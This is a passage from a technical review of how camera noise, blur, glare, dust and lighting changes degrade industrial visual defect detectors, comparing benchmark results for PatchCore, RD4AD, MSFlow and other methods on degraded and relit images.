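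A hair is long and thin, so it can look like a scratch, a crack or, on some products, a trapped fibre. *ISP-AD* shows a barely visible fibre as an example of a low-contrast defect, and a loose hair on top of the print might look much the same.

Water drops bend light and have bright highlights, so they can resemble bubbles or bumps and distort the view of fine scratches beneath them. A dried drop leaves a stain that is often darker at the edge than in the middle. *Sequential PatchCore* shows a stain that closely resembles a dent. To study such marks, it used seven aluminium plates with defects on both sides and added water stains, fingerprints and stickers to only one side of each. It reports that both the marks and disagreement over what to label a defect lowered detection performance.

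The table summarizes these effects. The entries are typical cases, and the lighting and the product can change them.

| Disturbance | Main effect | Defects it can hide | Defects it can resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon and read noise | Hides | Small pits, faint scratches | Specks, small pits |
| Row or column pattern | Imitates | Faint marks along the same line | Straight scratches, streaks |
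| Motion blur | Hides | Pits, scratches across the motion | Short scratches, when it smears a speck |
| Defocus | Hides | Pits above all, fine scratches in any direction | Soft stains, blurred print |
| Glare | Both | Scratches, stains and print faults in the bright area | Dents, bright scratches |
| Shadow | Hides inside, imitates at the edge | Low-contrast marks | Cracks, stains |
| Uneven light | Both | Gradual changes in shade, broad stains | Gradual changes in shade |
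| Dust | Imitates | Pits beneath it | Pits, inclusions, short scratches |
| Hair | Imitates | Fine marks beneath it | Scratches, cracks, trapped fibres |
| Water drops and stains | Imitates | Fine scratches beneath them | Dents, bubbles, stains |

*A Hybrid Framework for Statistical Feature Selection and Image-Based Noise-Defect Detection* (2024) reports that in poor scans, people often cannot tell the shape of noise from that of a real crack, dent or scratch by eye. Human labels can therefore be wrong, which makes false alarms hard to count. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* re-examines the images labelled good that its system had flagged, and concludes that most show faint but real defects that the inspectors had overlooked. The system also missed 6 of 96 defective sensors, mainly because the heat damage barely changed the coating's appearance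 or because the defect was near the edge of the sensor, where preprocessing artefacts may interfere.

### Reflections on a kitchen-hood assembly line

Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, report that bright overhead lamps at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey produced reflections and shadows on kitchen hoods, which made a defect detector less accurate. A robot arm moves a camera over the hoods' glass and metal surfaces, and the detector, a supervised model called YOLOv8, marks defects in the images. An operator then checks every marked area.

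The team added lamps to the inspection cell and moved them to make the light more even, then added images taken under the new lighting to the detector's training data. A polarising filter on the camera suppressed the reflections that remained on the glass. The lighting took several rounds of adjustment because the camera needed soft, controlled light while the people working beside the robot needed a well-lit room.

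After these changes, the detector was about 85% accurate compared with reference inspections. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the detector classified the backlit icons on the control buttons as defects. Because the icons are part of the product, better lighting alone is unlikely to prevent these false alarms, but more training images of defect-free white hoods might.

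The deployment shows that glare can be a serious problem on a real line, but not how much each remedy helped. Ünal and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the original lighting, and they changed the lamps, the training data and the filter without reporting a separate result for each. The 85% figure also combines false alarms with missed defects. If fewer than 15% of the items were defective, a system that passed every item would have scored higher.

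The team considered the accuracy acceptable for a pilot because the operator checks every marked area. These checks catch false alarms but not defects the detector fails to mark. Operators also looked at the hoods 82% less often than before, which reduces their chance of noticing a missed defect.

### What better capture can fix

Better image capture can prevent the loss of detail. For a fast-moving part, the most effective change is usually a short, bright flash. In the motion example, a lamp five times as bright would allow an exposure of 0.2 ms while still producing 10,000 electrons per pixel, so the scratch would keep most of its contrast.

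*Tool Wear Segmentation in Blanking Processes with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2023) describes such a set-up in a press that cuts sheet metal at 600 strokes a minute. The camera takes its picture at the top of the stroke, where the tool is slowest, with an exposure of 50 µs, during which the tool moves only 20 µm. An arch of LEDs behind a diffuser screen provides strong, even light. The developers relied mainly on the LEDs for brightness because opening the lens wider would have reduced the depth of focus.

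A correctly turned polarising filter blocks much of the glare from glass, because light reflected from glass at an angle is partly polarised. But the filter also removes at least half of the unpolarised light. Without a brighter lamp or a longer exposure, the signal from the 2% scratch would fall from 2 noise units to 1.4. Bare metal polarises reflected light much less than glass does, so a filter on the camera alone removes less glare from metal. Adding a second filter over the lamp can help.

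Averaging several pictures of a stationary part reduces random noise but does not remove a fixed reflection. *Role of Uncertainty in Model Development and Control Design* (2025) uses averaging instead of other denoising methods because it keeps all the detail in the scene if every picture has the same viewpoint. *Energy Aware Camera Location Search Algorithm for Increasing Precision of Observation* (2025) proposes moving the camera to find positions with less noise. On a fast line, there may not be enough time for either approach.

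Other remedies depend on the defect. Lighting from several directions can reveal defects that a single lamp would miss, as with the printed products. *Smart-Inspect* recommends gloves and a dust-free workspace to keep fingerprints and specks off the glass. Depth sensors measure shape instead of brightness, so in principle they can distinguish a dent from a flat water stain. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that depth data can be sparse and noisy, and that one part of an object may block the view of another.

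### How denoising can erase a faint defect

Denoising software usually has only one image of the part, so it cannot compare two exposures to find which variations disappear. Instead, it removes variations that look like noise, which often means removing small, faint defects too.

Smoothing an image can hide small defects. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it cuts independent noise to a third, but it cuts the contrast of a one-pixel pit to a ninth. A pit whose contrast was twice the noise now has a contrast of only 0.67 times the remaining noise, even though the picture looks cleaner.

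Neural networks can preserve edges better, but their training can also cause them to remove rare marks. Many learn to minimize the average squared difference between their output and a clean image. The best output by this measure is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. If one location in 1,000 on a surface has a mark that is 2 noise units dark, a pixel of exactly that darkness has a 0.7% probability of being a real mark, so the best output keeps 0.7% of the mark's contrast.

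A larger defect provides more evidence. If a scratch with the same contrast and rarity covers ten pixels and the network considers them together, the probability is almost 100% and the network keeps the scratch. With a quarter of the light, the probability falls to 13% and the network removes most of the scratch. Denoising is therefore most likely to erase faint defects in dim images, which are the images engineers have most reason to denoise.

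*Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (2023) measured this effect by testing a neural network on low-dose heart scans that show blood flow with a radioactive tracer. The denoised scans looked less noisy, but defects had less contrast. The study also calculated a mathematical observer's signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how well it can separate scans with defects from scans without them. This ratio fell after denoising for all four types of defect. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the network made both curves narrower but reduced the gap between them by a larger factor. The loss may be larger or smaller in factory images, but the same mechanism applies to any faint defect.

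Results from industrial images are mixed. In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) took electron-microscope images of defects from a public data set, blurred them, halved their resolution and added noise. They then restored the images in several ways and ran the same detector on every version. They counted a loss when the detector found less than 25% of a defect's pixels, and a false activation when it marked more than 0.2% of the defect-free pixels. With the unrestored images and those enlarged by simple interpolation, losses occurred in 46% to 49% of images with defects and false activations in 3% to 4% of all images. Restoring the images with a neural network reduced losses to 6.7% but raised false activations to 51.3%.

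The network preserved most defects in this test, but it also made the detector mark many sound areas as defective. Since the detector used the same threshold for every version of the images, the restoration may simply have raised the scores of sound and defective pixels alike. If so, a lower threshold on the unrestored images might also have caught many of the lost defects. An earlier study by Yang and Wang, which used a different detector and network, did find a loss of defects. The learned reconstructions closest to the original images revealed fewer defect pixels than images enlarged by bicubic interpolation, a standard method.

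A restored image's average similarity to a clean image is a poor guide to whether defects survived, because a small defect covers few pixels. Sharpness can also mislead. *A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) reports that some restorations of out-of-focus images looked sharp but put edges in the wrong place, which biased measurements of the lines in them. *TaskGuard* (2026) shows a detector mistaking a cow for a horse in a restored photograph of an everyday scene, although it had identified the cow correctly in the degraded version.

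How much of a scan the denoiser uses also affects which defects it preserves. *Plug-and-Play with 2.5D Artifact Reduction Prior* (2025) compared two ways of reducing noise in X-ray scans that show pores inside industrial parts. One processed each slice separately, while the other also used neighbouring slices. The single-slice method missed pores that the other preserved. When the noise differed from that in the training data, the method that used neighbouring slices still found more pores but also produced more false detections.

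A denoiser built for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. The network in *Deep Learning Assisted Denoising of Experimental Micrographs* (2025) removes deep and faint scratches, pits and water stains from microscope images of metal. This helps researchers study the metal's grain structure, where polishing scratches are noise, but in surface inspection the same network would remove the defects that inspectors need to find.

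Software could in principle decide for each image whether to use a restored version. Yang and Wang tested a system that chose between the unrestored image, five restored versions and human review. They required statistical evidence that losses and false activations would each stay below 15% among automatically accepted images. The system met this requirement in only one of five training runs. A simpler system that always used bicubic interpolation and sent doubtful images to review met it in three.

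## How vision detectors respond to artificially degraded images

Tests with artificially degraded images isolate a detector's response to noise, because the inspected parts stay the same and any change in the scores comes from the degradation. The size of that change depends on the strength of the degradation and how the detector calculates its score.

### How the main detector families score an image

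Most recent one-class detectors begin with a neural network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. The network's layers describe each area of an image with lists of numbers called features. Early layers respond to fine detail such as edges and grain, while later layers combine information from wider areas. Noise in the image changes these features before the detector uses them to calculate a score.

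PatchCore's basic score for an image *x* is the largest distance from any of its patches *p* to the closest good patch *m* in the memory bank *M*:

*A*(*x*) = maxₚ minₘ ‖*p* − *m*‖

The full method then adjusts this distance using further neighbours. An error that noise adds to a patch's features can change the patch's distance from the bank by at most the length of that error. Random errors in a long list of features are usually almost at right angles to the line between the patch and its neighbour, so the lengths combine as in a right-angled triangle. With an error of length 3, a good patch's distance rises from 1 to √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2, and a defective patch's distance rises from 3 to √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2. The gap between them shrinks from 2.0 to about 1.1.

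RD4AD compares features from the pretrained network, called the "teacher", with features rebuilt by a "student" network, which learns from defect-free images to rebuild the teacher's features from a compact summary of them. At each location, the score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the original and rebuilt features, so identical features score 0. The student should rebuild ordinary surfaces well and defects badly. But the compact summary can hold little random grain, so the student may rebuild a clean version of a noisy surface. If grain adds a component half as long as the clean features and at right angles to them, a defect-free surface would then score 0.11 instead of 0.

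MSFlow is a normalizing flow, a reversible transformation *f* that turns the features *h* of good images into numbers *z* = *f*(*h*) that follow a standard bell curve. Its score rises as the estimated probability of the features falls:

*A*(*h*) = ½‖*z*‖² − log|det ∂*f*/∂*h*| + constant

The middle term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the features. The flow has to stretch the directions in which good images hardly vary to give every direction a spread of 1. Suppose good features have a spread of 0.1 in one direction and 1 in another, and the flow simply rescales both. A deviation of 0.3 from the average adds 4.5 to the score in the narrow direction but only 0.045 in the wide one, whereas PatchCore's distance treats the two directions alike. This stretching means a flow can detect a very slight departure from normal, but it can also amplify slight noise.

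DRAEM and GLASS learn from artificial defects. DRAEM adds unrelated textures to good images and learns to separate the altered areas from the original surface. GLASS also creates artificial anomalies in the features extracted from images, including some that are close to normal. Both detectors can flag noise that resembles their artificial defects. SimpleNet adds random noise to the features of good patches and learns to label the result as anomalous, so it may also flag camera grain that shifts features at random.

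A supervised classifier gives each class *k* a raw score *z*ₖ and converts the scores to proportions that sum to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with six defect classes gives "scratch" a raw score of 4, "inclusion" 2 and each of the other four 0. It reports a scratch with 83% confidence. If noise lowers the scratch score by 1 and raises the inclusion score by 1.5, it reports an inclusion with 58% confidence. The classifier always outputs one of the six classes, even when noise has made the image unlike all of them.

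### Eight detectors on degraded test images

Baitieva and colleagues trained eight one-class detectors on unaltered images and then degraded the test images. They used eight product categories from Real-IAD, a collection with laboratory-made defects; three from BTAD, an industrial collection; and the single product in VAD. For each test image, their software randomly chose one or two of the groups below and applied one transformation from each.

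| Group | Transformation | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and camera quality | Gaussian blur | 7-pixel kernel, spread 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Motion and camera quality | Gaussian noise | Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1.0, scale 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Lighting | Colour jitter | Brightness, contrast and saturation factors of 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Lighting | Random shadow | Three layers, brightness factor 0 |
| Camera position | Rotation | Up to 5° either way |
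| Camera position | Cropping | Scale 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Camera position | Perspective | Distortion scale 0.2 |

These settings come from the appendix to Baitieva and colleagues' paper. The main text also mentions salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), which is missing from the appendix. They applied the degradations with three random seeds and averaged the results.

They also tested the detectors on AeBAD, a collection of photographs of aircraft engine blades. Its creators changed the background, lighting or camera angle while taking the photographs. The first table below gives the AUROC for whole images, in percent, and averages the figures for Real-IAD, BTAD and VAD.

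| Detector (AUROC) | Three collections, unaltered | Three collections, degraded | AeBAD, no shift | AeBAD, photographed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 60.4 | 52.1 |
| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 54.8 |
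| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

The second table gives AU-PRO for the same tests, also in percent. It leaves out VAD, which has no markings of the defective pixels.

| Detector (AU-PRO) | Real-IAD and BTAD, unaltered | Real-IAD and BTAD, degraded | AeBAD, no shift | AeBAD, photographed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 84.5 | 29.9 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| RD4AD | 87.3 | 18.5 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
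| MMR | 87.1 | 21.1 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| CSFlow | 52.7 | 15.7 | 33.4 | 29.4 |
| MSFlow | 74.1 | 3.5 | 70.0 | 36.9 |
| SimpleNet | 72.8 | 15.6 | 76.7 | 66.9 |
| DRAEM | 69.7 | 13.0 | 70.4 | 44.0 |
| GLASS | 64.1 | 11.8 | 86.5 | 81.6 |

CSFlow is another normalizing flow. MMR hides parts of an image and learns to reconstruct the features of the whole.

PatchCore and RD4AD were less than one point apart on the unaltered images. After the degradation, PatchCore's AUROC was 74.4% and RD4AD's was 48.6%, about what random guessing would give. Six of the eight detectors ended below 60%.

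PatchCore's AUROC losses also varied between collections, at 7.7 points on BTAD, 18.6 on VAD and 25.5 on the Real-IAD products. Real-IAD has many small defects and one BTAD category has unusually large ones, so this pattern fits the earlier calculations, in which noise and blur hid small defects most easily. RD4AD doesn't show the same pattern, though, as it lost 48.1 points on BTAD and 45.3 on Real-IAD.

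The experiment cannot isolate the effect of camera noise because Baitieva and colleagues don't report separate results for each transformation. If the software chose one group of transformations as often as it chose two, only about a quarter of the test images received added grain and another quarter received blur, while half had a changed camera position. Some transformations may also have made the test less reliable. Cropping can remove a defect near the edge while the image keeps its "defective" label, an objection the researchers also raise to the centre crop in other studies. Rotation and perspective changes move a defect, and the researchers don't state whether they moved its marked outline to match. If they did not, AU-PRO would fall even for a detector that still found the defect.

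Mixing several degradations in one test set also lowers AUROC. In the earlier bell-curve model, raising the scores of half the images by 1 reduced AUROC only from 98% to 97%. Raising them by 5 would reduce it to 76%, because good parts in that half would usually score higher than defective parts in the other half.

Part of the measured loss may therefore come from differences between degradations rather than from hidden defects, and a factory with steady conditions could recover that part by recalibrating. Baitieva and colleagues remark that most of the detectors could detect a change in imaging conditions, which suggests that the degradations shifted the scores substantially.

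### Are early network layers to blame?

Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore's performance fell least because it uses the second and third blocks of the pretrained network but not the first. They suspect that features from the first block may explain the larger losses of RD4AD and MSFlow. The idea is plausible because early features describe small areas, where grain and blur change much of the information. Later features draw on more pixels, so random errors can partly cancel. Baitieva and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving out the early features makes PatchCore less able to detect small defects.

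SimpleNet's results are the strongest evidence against this explanation. It uses a feature extractor similar to PatchCore's, yet its AUROC fell from 80.7% to 56.5%. It kept only 21% of its lead over random guessing, compared with 59% for PatchCore. The two detectors differ mainly in how they use the features, since PatchCore measures distances and SimpleNet uses a classifier trained to flag random changes. RD4AD's results on the engine blades also fit the explanation poorly. If its early features were fragile under any change of imaging, it should have done badly there too, but it lost only 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 for SimpleNet.

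Early layers could still contribute to the losses from grain and blur, which AeBAD's photographed shifts do not include. Baitieva and colleagues compared complete detectors that differ in several ways at once, so their results do not isolate the effect of early layers. To test that effect, researchers would have to run the same detector with and without the first block and apply one degradation at a time.

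### Why artificial and photographed shifts disagree

The photographed shifts on AeBAD lowered PatchCore's AUROC by 1.6 points and RD4AD's by 3.7, while the artificial degradations lowered them by 17.2 and 42.1. Most detectors started with much lower scores on AeBAD and so had less room to fall, which makes the smaller drops weak evidence that artificial tests greatly exaggerate the problem.

Three detectors lost a much larger share of their original lead over random guessing in the artificial test than in the photographed one. PatchCore lost 41% of its lead in the artificial test and 7% in the photographed one, MMR lost 63% and 9%, and RD4AD lost all of its lead in the artificial test but only 12% in the photographed one. MSFlow lost 91% and 94%, SimpleNet 79% and 80%, and GLASS 84% and 75%, so the photographed shifts harmed these detectors about as much as the artificial ones. The AeBAD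 shares are less certain because some of the original leads were only about ten points.

The type of change probably explains much of the disagreement for the other three. Moving a lamp or camera leaves the fine texture of the metal visible, whereas added grain and blur alter it throughout the image. The artificial shadows may also be much harsher than real ones, since a brightness factor of 0 suggests complete blackness. Baitieva and colleagues also calculated results separately for each photographed shift and then averaged them, so mixing different conditions in one ranking probably lowers AUROC less on AeBAD.

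AeBAD also covers only one type of object and includes no deliberately noisy or blurred photographs. The same researchers developed AeBAD and MMR, the detector with the highest AUROC on it, so they may have designed MMR with these particular changes in mind.

Whole-image results can fall even when a detector still finds most defects, as happened with GLASS. On AeBAD, its AU-PRO fell by 4.9 points, from 86.5% to 81.6%, but its AUROC fell by 17.1 points. This could happen if the new conditions created a few high-scoring spots on good blades. Such spots cover too little area to affect AU-PRO much, but a single one can raise the score of the whole image.

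### Detectors that learn from noisy images

Noise can also be present when engineers set up a detector. Papadam, Papaioannidis and colleagues tested this situation in *X-ray Anomaly Detection in Industrial Pipelines*, although they describe their results as robustness to noise in general. They work on a crawler that moves along insulated steel pipes and takes X-ray images with rays that pass through the insulation but not the steel. In a good image, the boundary between pipe and insulation is almost straight, and corrosion makes it irregular.

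The team trained each detector on 300 images of sound pipes and tested it on 2,000 sound and 2,000 corroded ones, all reduced to 112 × 112 pixels. They degraded only the training images, adding Poisson noise, which imitates the random arrival of X-ray photons, and horizontal motion blur 15, 30 or 45 pixels wide. The table gives AUROC in percent on the unaltered test images.

| Detector | Type | No added noise | High Poisson noise | High motion blur | Medium noise and blur |
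|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Memory bank | 98.3 | 92.8 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| STFPM | Teacher and student | 96.2 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 74.5 |
| DFKDE | Memory bank | 95.9 | 81.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| PaDiM | Memory bank | 91.5 | 76.8 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| DFM | Distribution of features | 95.2 | 79.5 | 46.8 | 54.2 |
| FastFlow | Normalizing flow | 96.9 | 69.5 | 37.2 | 42.8 |
| U-Flow | Normalizing flow | 99.1 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 69.5 |

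U-Flow did best without noise but fell behind PatchCore when the training images contained even a low level of Poisson noise. FastFlow's 37.2% is worse than guessing, so it usually gave sound pipes higher scores than corroded ones. Blur along the pipe barely changes a straight boundary but removes fine grain from the rest of the image. After training on blurred images, every sharp test image contains detail that was missing from the training images, which may affect a flow model's scores more than the shape of the boundary does.

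These results apply when engineers collect training images with a poor camera and later improve it. They do not show what would happen if noise appeared after a detector had learned from clear images. Still, they are consistent with Baitieva and colleagues' finding that PatchCore is comparatively robust and flow-based detectors can be fragile. Among the teacher-and-student detectors, STFPM was robust but RD4AD was not. This may be because STFPM's student receives the image itself, so noise can affect both networks in similar ways, whereas RD4AD's student receives only the teacher's compact summary.

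Small differences in the table are unreliable. Papadam and colleagues give one result for each condition, and some detectors scored higher under high Poisson noise than under medium noise. FastFlow, for example, rose from 62.2% to 69.5%.

Poor images can also weaken a system that learns a defect type from a few examples. *UniSpector* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the battery maker LG Energy Solution, describes a detector for new types of defect. A user draws a box around a defect in each of up to five example images, and the software searches other images for the same type. The team blurred the example images but left the inspected images sharp. They measured average precision, which is high when correct boxes rank above wrong ones. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

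On VisA, a collection of varied products, the score fell from 32.5% with sharp examples to 30.0% at a blur spread of 1.5 pixels and 23.4% at 3 pixels. On magnetic tiles, it fell from 64.2% to 63.5% and 57.0% at the same blur levels. Very light blur appeared to help slightly, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the removal of fine noise. These gains of 0.7 to 0.8 points could be chance variation, because the same system scored 63.3% on the tiles in their main comparison, 0.9 points below the sharp-image result here. The experiment suggests that users can tolerate slightly blurred examples, but it does not show how well the system finds defects in blurred production images.

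Kim and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, which relate images to text and let users describe a defect in words instead of marking examples. On unblurred images, these models had an average precision of 5% to 9%, compared with 40.9% for UniSpector, so noise was not the main cause of their low scores. Baitieva and colleagues did not include vision-language models in their comparison.

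### Defect classifiers on degraded images

In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) tested how noise affects a supervised classifier's choice between defect types. They used a public set of 1,799 steel images with six types of surface defect. The language model in the system's name writes reports from the classifier's results and never receives the image. On 270 unaltered test images, the classifier made two mistakes. It labelled a scratch as an inclusion (foreign material in the steel) and an inclusion as a pitted surface.

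They then added blur, brightness changes and Gaussian noise at three strengths. Each image had a 70% chance of receiving each degradation, independently of the other two. Noise strength is given here as a standard deviation relative to the full range from black to white.

| Strength | Blur radius | Brightness factor | Noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 6% | 87.8% |
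| Medium | 1.2 | 0.76 to 1.24 | 12% | 38.5% |
| Strong | 1.8 | 0.64 to 1.36 | 18% | 33.7% |

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya don't report which types the classifier confused in degraded images. At medium strength, its average recall over the six classes was 38.5%, while its average precision was 73.5%. This gap could occur if the classifier put most degraded images into one or two classes. Those classes would have low precision, but the few images it assigned to the other classes would mostly be correct.

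The added grain alone could account for much of this result. At each strength, about 30% of the images received no grain. If the classifier put every grainy image into a single class, it would be right for one in six of them. To reach the reported accuracies, it would have to classify about 89% of the grain-free images correctly at medium strength and 73% at high strength. Both figures are plausible for images with only blur or brightness changes, but Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya would have to test each degradation separately to confirm this.

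Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's system accepts steel with scratches, sends inclusions and pits for rework, and rejects steel with patches or rolled-in scale. If noise makes a patch look like a scratch, the system could pass steel it should reject. The system sends an image to a person if the classifier's confidence is below 90% or the two most likely classes are within 10 percentage points of each other. On unaltered images, this rule caught both of the classifier's errors, but it sent 237 of the 270 images for review. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya did not report the classifier's confidence on degraded images, so it is unclear whether the rule would catch errors caused by noise. The collection also has no defect-free images, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

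Kurniasari, Hanifah and Sofi (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, tested three networks that mark defective pixels on magnetic tiles, using images of 49 defective and 150 defect-free tiles. They applied noise, blur, added brightness and reduced contrast separately, each at five strengths. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the correctly marked area divided by the sum of the marked area and the true defect area. A score of 1 is perfect.

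On unaltered images, the three networks scored between 0.57 and 0.62, with no statistically significant differences. Averaged over all the degradations, SegFormer scored 0.29, DeepLabV3+ 0.20 and U-Net 0.19. SegFormer uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image, while the other two rely on local filters.

Under added noise, however, SegFormer had the lowest Dice score of the three networks. At the strongest noise setting, DeepLabV3+ marked 79% of the area of good tiles as defective and U-Net marked 48%. SegFormer marked only 3.6%, but it marked at least one pixel on 88% of the good tiles, and a factory that rejected any tile with a marked pixel would have discarded all of these. Ignoring very small marks might have saved some of them, but the study does not report how many. All three networks used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so some of the false markings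 may come from shifted scores, which a new threshold could correct.

The paper's findings need confirmation because it appeared in the first issue of a new journal, which accepted it eight days after submission. However, the team kept all images of the same tile together when dividing the data, so no network was tested on a tile it had already seen.

Both classifier studies added strong noise, which limits how well their results apply to factories. Kurniasari and colleagues used noise of 8% to 38% of the full brightness range. In the earlier camera example, a pixel with 10,000 electrons had photon noise of 1%. At full brightness, photon noise alone would reach 6% only if the pixel collected about 280 electrons, and 38% only if it collected about seven. Dark noise and high gain can make real images worse, but the strongest settings represent extremely poor capture. Even the mildest noise in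 both studies exceeded the 5% maximum in Baitieva and colleagues' experiment, if that experiment's scale setting multiplies the noise as its name suggests.

### Training with added noise

Neither classifier study added grain or blur to its training images. Adding them can train a model to ignore such variations. For a supervised classifier, engineers add noise to the labelled images and keep the labels unchanged. For a one-class detector, they add noise to good images so that the model treats it as normal.

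*HLGFA* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that processes each image at high and low resolution. A small trainable network adjusts the low-resolution features to match the high-resolution ones, and the anomaly score is the remaining mismatch, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. The network trains only on good images, so it should match features less well where there is a defect. Hairs, stains and dirt on good products caused false alarms, so Zhou and colleagues added scattered spots and stripes to both versions of the good images during training. The network therefore also learned to match features around such marks.

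Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on MVTec AD, a standard public collection with laboratory-made defects. With the simulated spots and stripes, AUROC for whole images rose from 96.7% to 97.4%. Average precision for individual pixels rose much more, from 57.0% to 65.3%, so the detector separated defective pixels from the background more cleanly. They did not add hairs, stains or other noise to the test images, so the results show better detection on ordinary images but do not measure how many false alarms the simulated marks prevented on dirty ones.

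The method could also teach a detector to ignore small defects. PatchCore's formula shows why, although HLGFA lacks the memory bank that PatchCore uses. Adding noisy patches to the bank can reduce a test patch's distance to its nearest neighbour but never increase it. Suppose a small pit is 3 units from the nearest good patch and the threshold is 2.05, so the detector flags it. If a simulated dark spot in the new bank is 1.5 units from the pit, the pit's score falls to 1.5 and the detector passes it. A dust speck that previously caused a false alarm would pass for the same reason. If the pit and the speck have the same features, no choice of training noise can separate them.

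Another step in HLGFA might suppress small defects. It reduces the anomaly score wherever a location differs strongly from its neighbours, on the assumption that the measurement there is unreliable, but a tiny pit in a smooth surface also differs from its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues do not report results by defect size, so small defects could have become harder to find even though the averages improved.

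The simulated marks also have to suit the product. Zhou and colleagues found cracks among the harmless patterns on good products, and some of their simulated marks imitate these cracks. If a crack is a defect on the part being inspected, the same training would teach the detector to accept it. Before adopting such training, engineers can test detectors trained with and without the added noise on parts with the smallest unacceptable defects and compare how many each misses.

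## How vision detectors perform under real changes of lighting and viewpoint

Software can darken or blur an existing photograph, but a real change of lighting also moves shadows, creates new reflections and alters how light passes through glass. Several research groups have therefore taken new photographs after changing the lamps or the camera. In the largest of these tests, some detectors lost less than a tenth of their score and others lost more than half.

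### One scene under several lights

MVTec AD 2 is a collection of more than 8,000 high-resolution images from the machine-vision company MVTec. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) explain in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that leading detectors often scored within one percentage point of each other on older collections, too close for a meaningful comparison. The eight new categories are cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts, and they include shiny and transparent surfaces, overlapping objects and very small defects. No detector the team tested reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

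Each category has at least four lighting conditions, including regular light, underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources. The training images show only defect-free objects under regular light. According to MVTec, the public test set covers every lighting condition and marks the defective pixels. A "regular" test set uses only the training light, and a "mixed" set shows the same scenes under varied light. Any difference between a detector's scores on the regular and mixed sets therefore comes from the lighting.

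The organisers chose the lighting for each mixed image at random from the category's four to six conditions. If all were equally likely, about a sixth to a quarter of the mixed images have regular lighting, so the comparison somewhat understates the effect of new lighting.

Anyone can download the images in the regular and mixed sets, but MVTec keeps the markings secret and calculates the scores on its own server, so teams can't fit a threshold to the answers. They do know which lighting changes to expect, because the public set contains them all, whereas a factory can't see in advance how its lamps will look after three years of use.

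### Scores with and without the lighting change

The fullest comparison uses the segmentation F1 score, the same measure as the Dice score used in the study of magnetic tiles. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked pixels that are defective, and recall, the share of defective pixels that the detector marks. F1 requires a fixed threshold, so it can fall because new lighting hides defects or because the lighting shifts all the detector's scores.

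*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of seven established detectors, averaged over the eight categories. EfficientAD is a fast teacher-student detector, RD++ extends RD4AD, and DSR learns from artificial anomalies. The relative drop is the decrease in score divided by the score under regular light.

| Detector | F1, regular light (%) | F1, mixed light (%) | Relative drop |
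|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| RD++ | 19.2 | 16.7 | 13% |
| RD4AD | 18.1 | 16.7 | 8% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| DSR | 10.9 | 9.5 | 13% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |

MSFlow and SimpleNet lost more than half of their scores, while RD4AD lost little. The results were similar on AeBAD's photographs of engine blades. RD4AD's poor result on artificially degraded images therefore did not reliably predict its performance under new lighting.

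Results for individual products varied widely around the averages. EfficientAD's score on rice fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, but on fruit jelly it fell only from 20.8% to 18.2%.

PatchCore's small relative drop means little, because its score was already very low. Its threshold was probably a large part of the problem. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AU-PRO of 53.8% for PatchCore, not far below EfficientAD's 58.7%, so PatchCore's anomaly scores did contain information about where the defects were. The paper gives the false-alarm limit for these AU-PRO values as 5%, but they look more like values for a limit of 30%. For another detector, INP-Former, raising the limit from 5% to 30% increases AU-PRO on the public set from 26.7% to 54.9%.

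AU-PRO averages over many thresholds, so it can show whether a badly placed threshold explains the losses. MSFlow's AU-PRO fell by 51.1% under mixed light, so the threshold was not its only problem. However, mixing conditions in one test set can lower AU-PRO, as it does AUROC. Suppose one condition supplies a fifth of the normal pixels, and a quarter of those score very high. Those high-scoring pixels would use up a 5% false-alarm limit by themselves and lower the result for every other condition. A separate threshold for each condition could recover that part of the loss.

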